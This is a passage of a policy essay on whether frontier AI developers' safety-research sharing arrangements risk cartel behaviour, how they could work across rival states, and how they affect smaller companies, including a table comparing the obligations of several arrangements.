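Car makers faced similar charges in 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. But the Commission said the companies could lawfully agree on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and develop dosing software together.

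Frontier developers could end up in the car makers' position. Suppose three of them pool their work on deception probes, and the results suggest that a good probe would force each to delay a profitable model. They might all tell regulators that probes aren't ready. Regulators would struggle to contradict them, because nobody else can test probes on those models. A pool should therefore leave each member free to adopt a method early, advertise it and charge for it, and members should not speak jointly about what is feasible. The pool also needs competent outsiders who can prove its members wrong, so the proposals for outside access matter even if companies share freely with one another.

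### Sharing between rival states

Most of these clubs consist of American companies, although Chinese developers also build advanced models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that the risk depends heavily on the subject. Shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement) look the most suitable. For example, two governments could agree on how to report a probe's error rate without showing each other their models.

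ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Common tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. But he also wants the United States to keep its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily*, which called his plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". No court or agency could punish the United States or China for withholding a finding, so each would have to rely on the other's wish to keep receiving findings in return.

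### Whether clubs protect the companies that run them

Smaller American and allied companies have a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but says they cannot be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

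A safety club could hurt smaller rivals even if its members meant well. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $200 million. Members who help set a release test learn about it early and can argue for one that their own models pass. If members share methods only with each other, outsiders have to rediscover them. aicentral gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, while everyone else had no access to the model.

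Supporters of the clubs can reply that only a few companies have the most dangerous models, so those companies have to take part. Hassabis argued that thorough tests need staff and computing power that few outside the industry can afford. Rules can also exempt small companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he accuses.

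The reply is more convincing for some arrangements than for others. Two companies that test each other's models do Cohere no harm, but a Standards Authority that certifies auditors and sets tests could harm it considerably, especially if buyers began to insist on the authority's approval. The authority's founders could answer much of the complaint by giving smaller developers and independent researchers votes, charging fees in proportion to revenue and publishing its methods, but they have announced none of these measures so far.

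### The rules a working commons needs

Ostrom's principles ask who belongs, what members owe, who checks and what happens to those who cheat. The arrangements answer these questions very unevenly.

| Arrangement | What participants must give | Who checks | Consequence of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Nothing specific in public | No known outsider | None announced |
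| Cross-testing | Access to their own released models | The rival | The rival can end its side of the exchange |
| Standards Authority | Undecided | Auditors it certifies | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits, but no research | An auditor the company hires | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's assessors | Deep access, from OpenAI | The assessors | Criticism, if they can publish it |
| Analog models | A small model and its training scripts | Regulators | Fines or a suspended release |
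| Alignment Project | A research proposal and the work | The funders | No further money |

Cross-testing comes closest to a working bargain, because each company provides the same thing it receives and can easily tell if the other stops. It also covers the least research. The analog rule would be the most strongly enforced, but it has not been put into practice.

None of these arrangements obliges a company to report a safety method that failed, and rivals can't tell when such a report is missing. An embedded assessor might notice, since OpenAI lets assessors read source code and question researchers where their task requires it. Assessors currently judge models and safeguards, but a company could also ask one to publish each year how many safety methods the company had tried and how many it had reported. These counts would reveal almost nothing to competitors and would give outsiders the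 numbers they need to tell whether the company is open.

A club can also be too small to benefit its members. In the earlier example, a pool for probe results needed at least five members to be worth joining, so three frontier developers on the same terms would each lose by forming one. The developers may value one another's results much more than members did in that example, since the results come from frontier models. If they don't, they have a selfish reason to admit universities and smaller companies that would contribute their own results.
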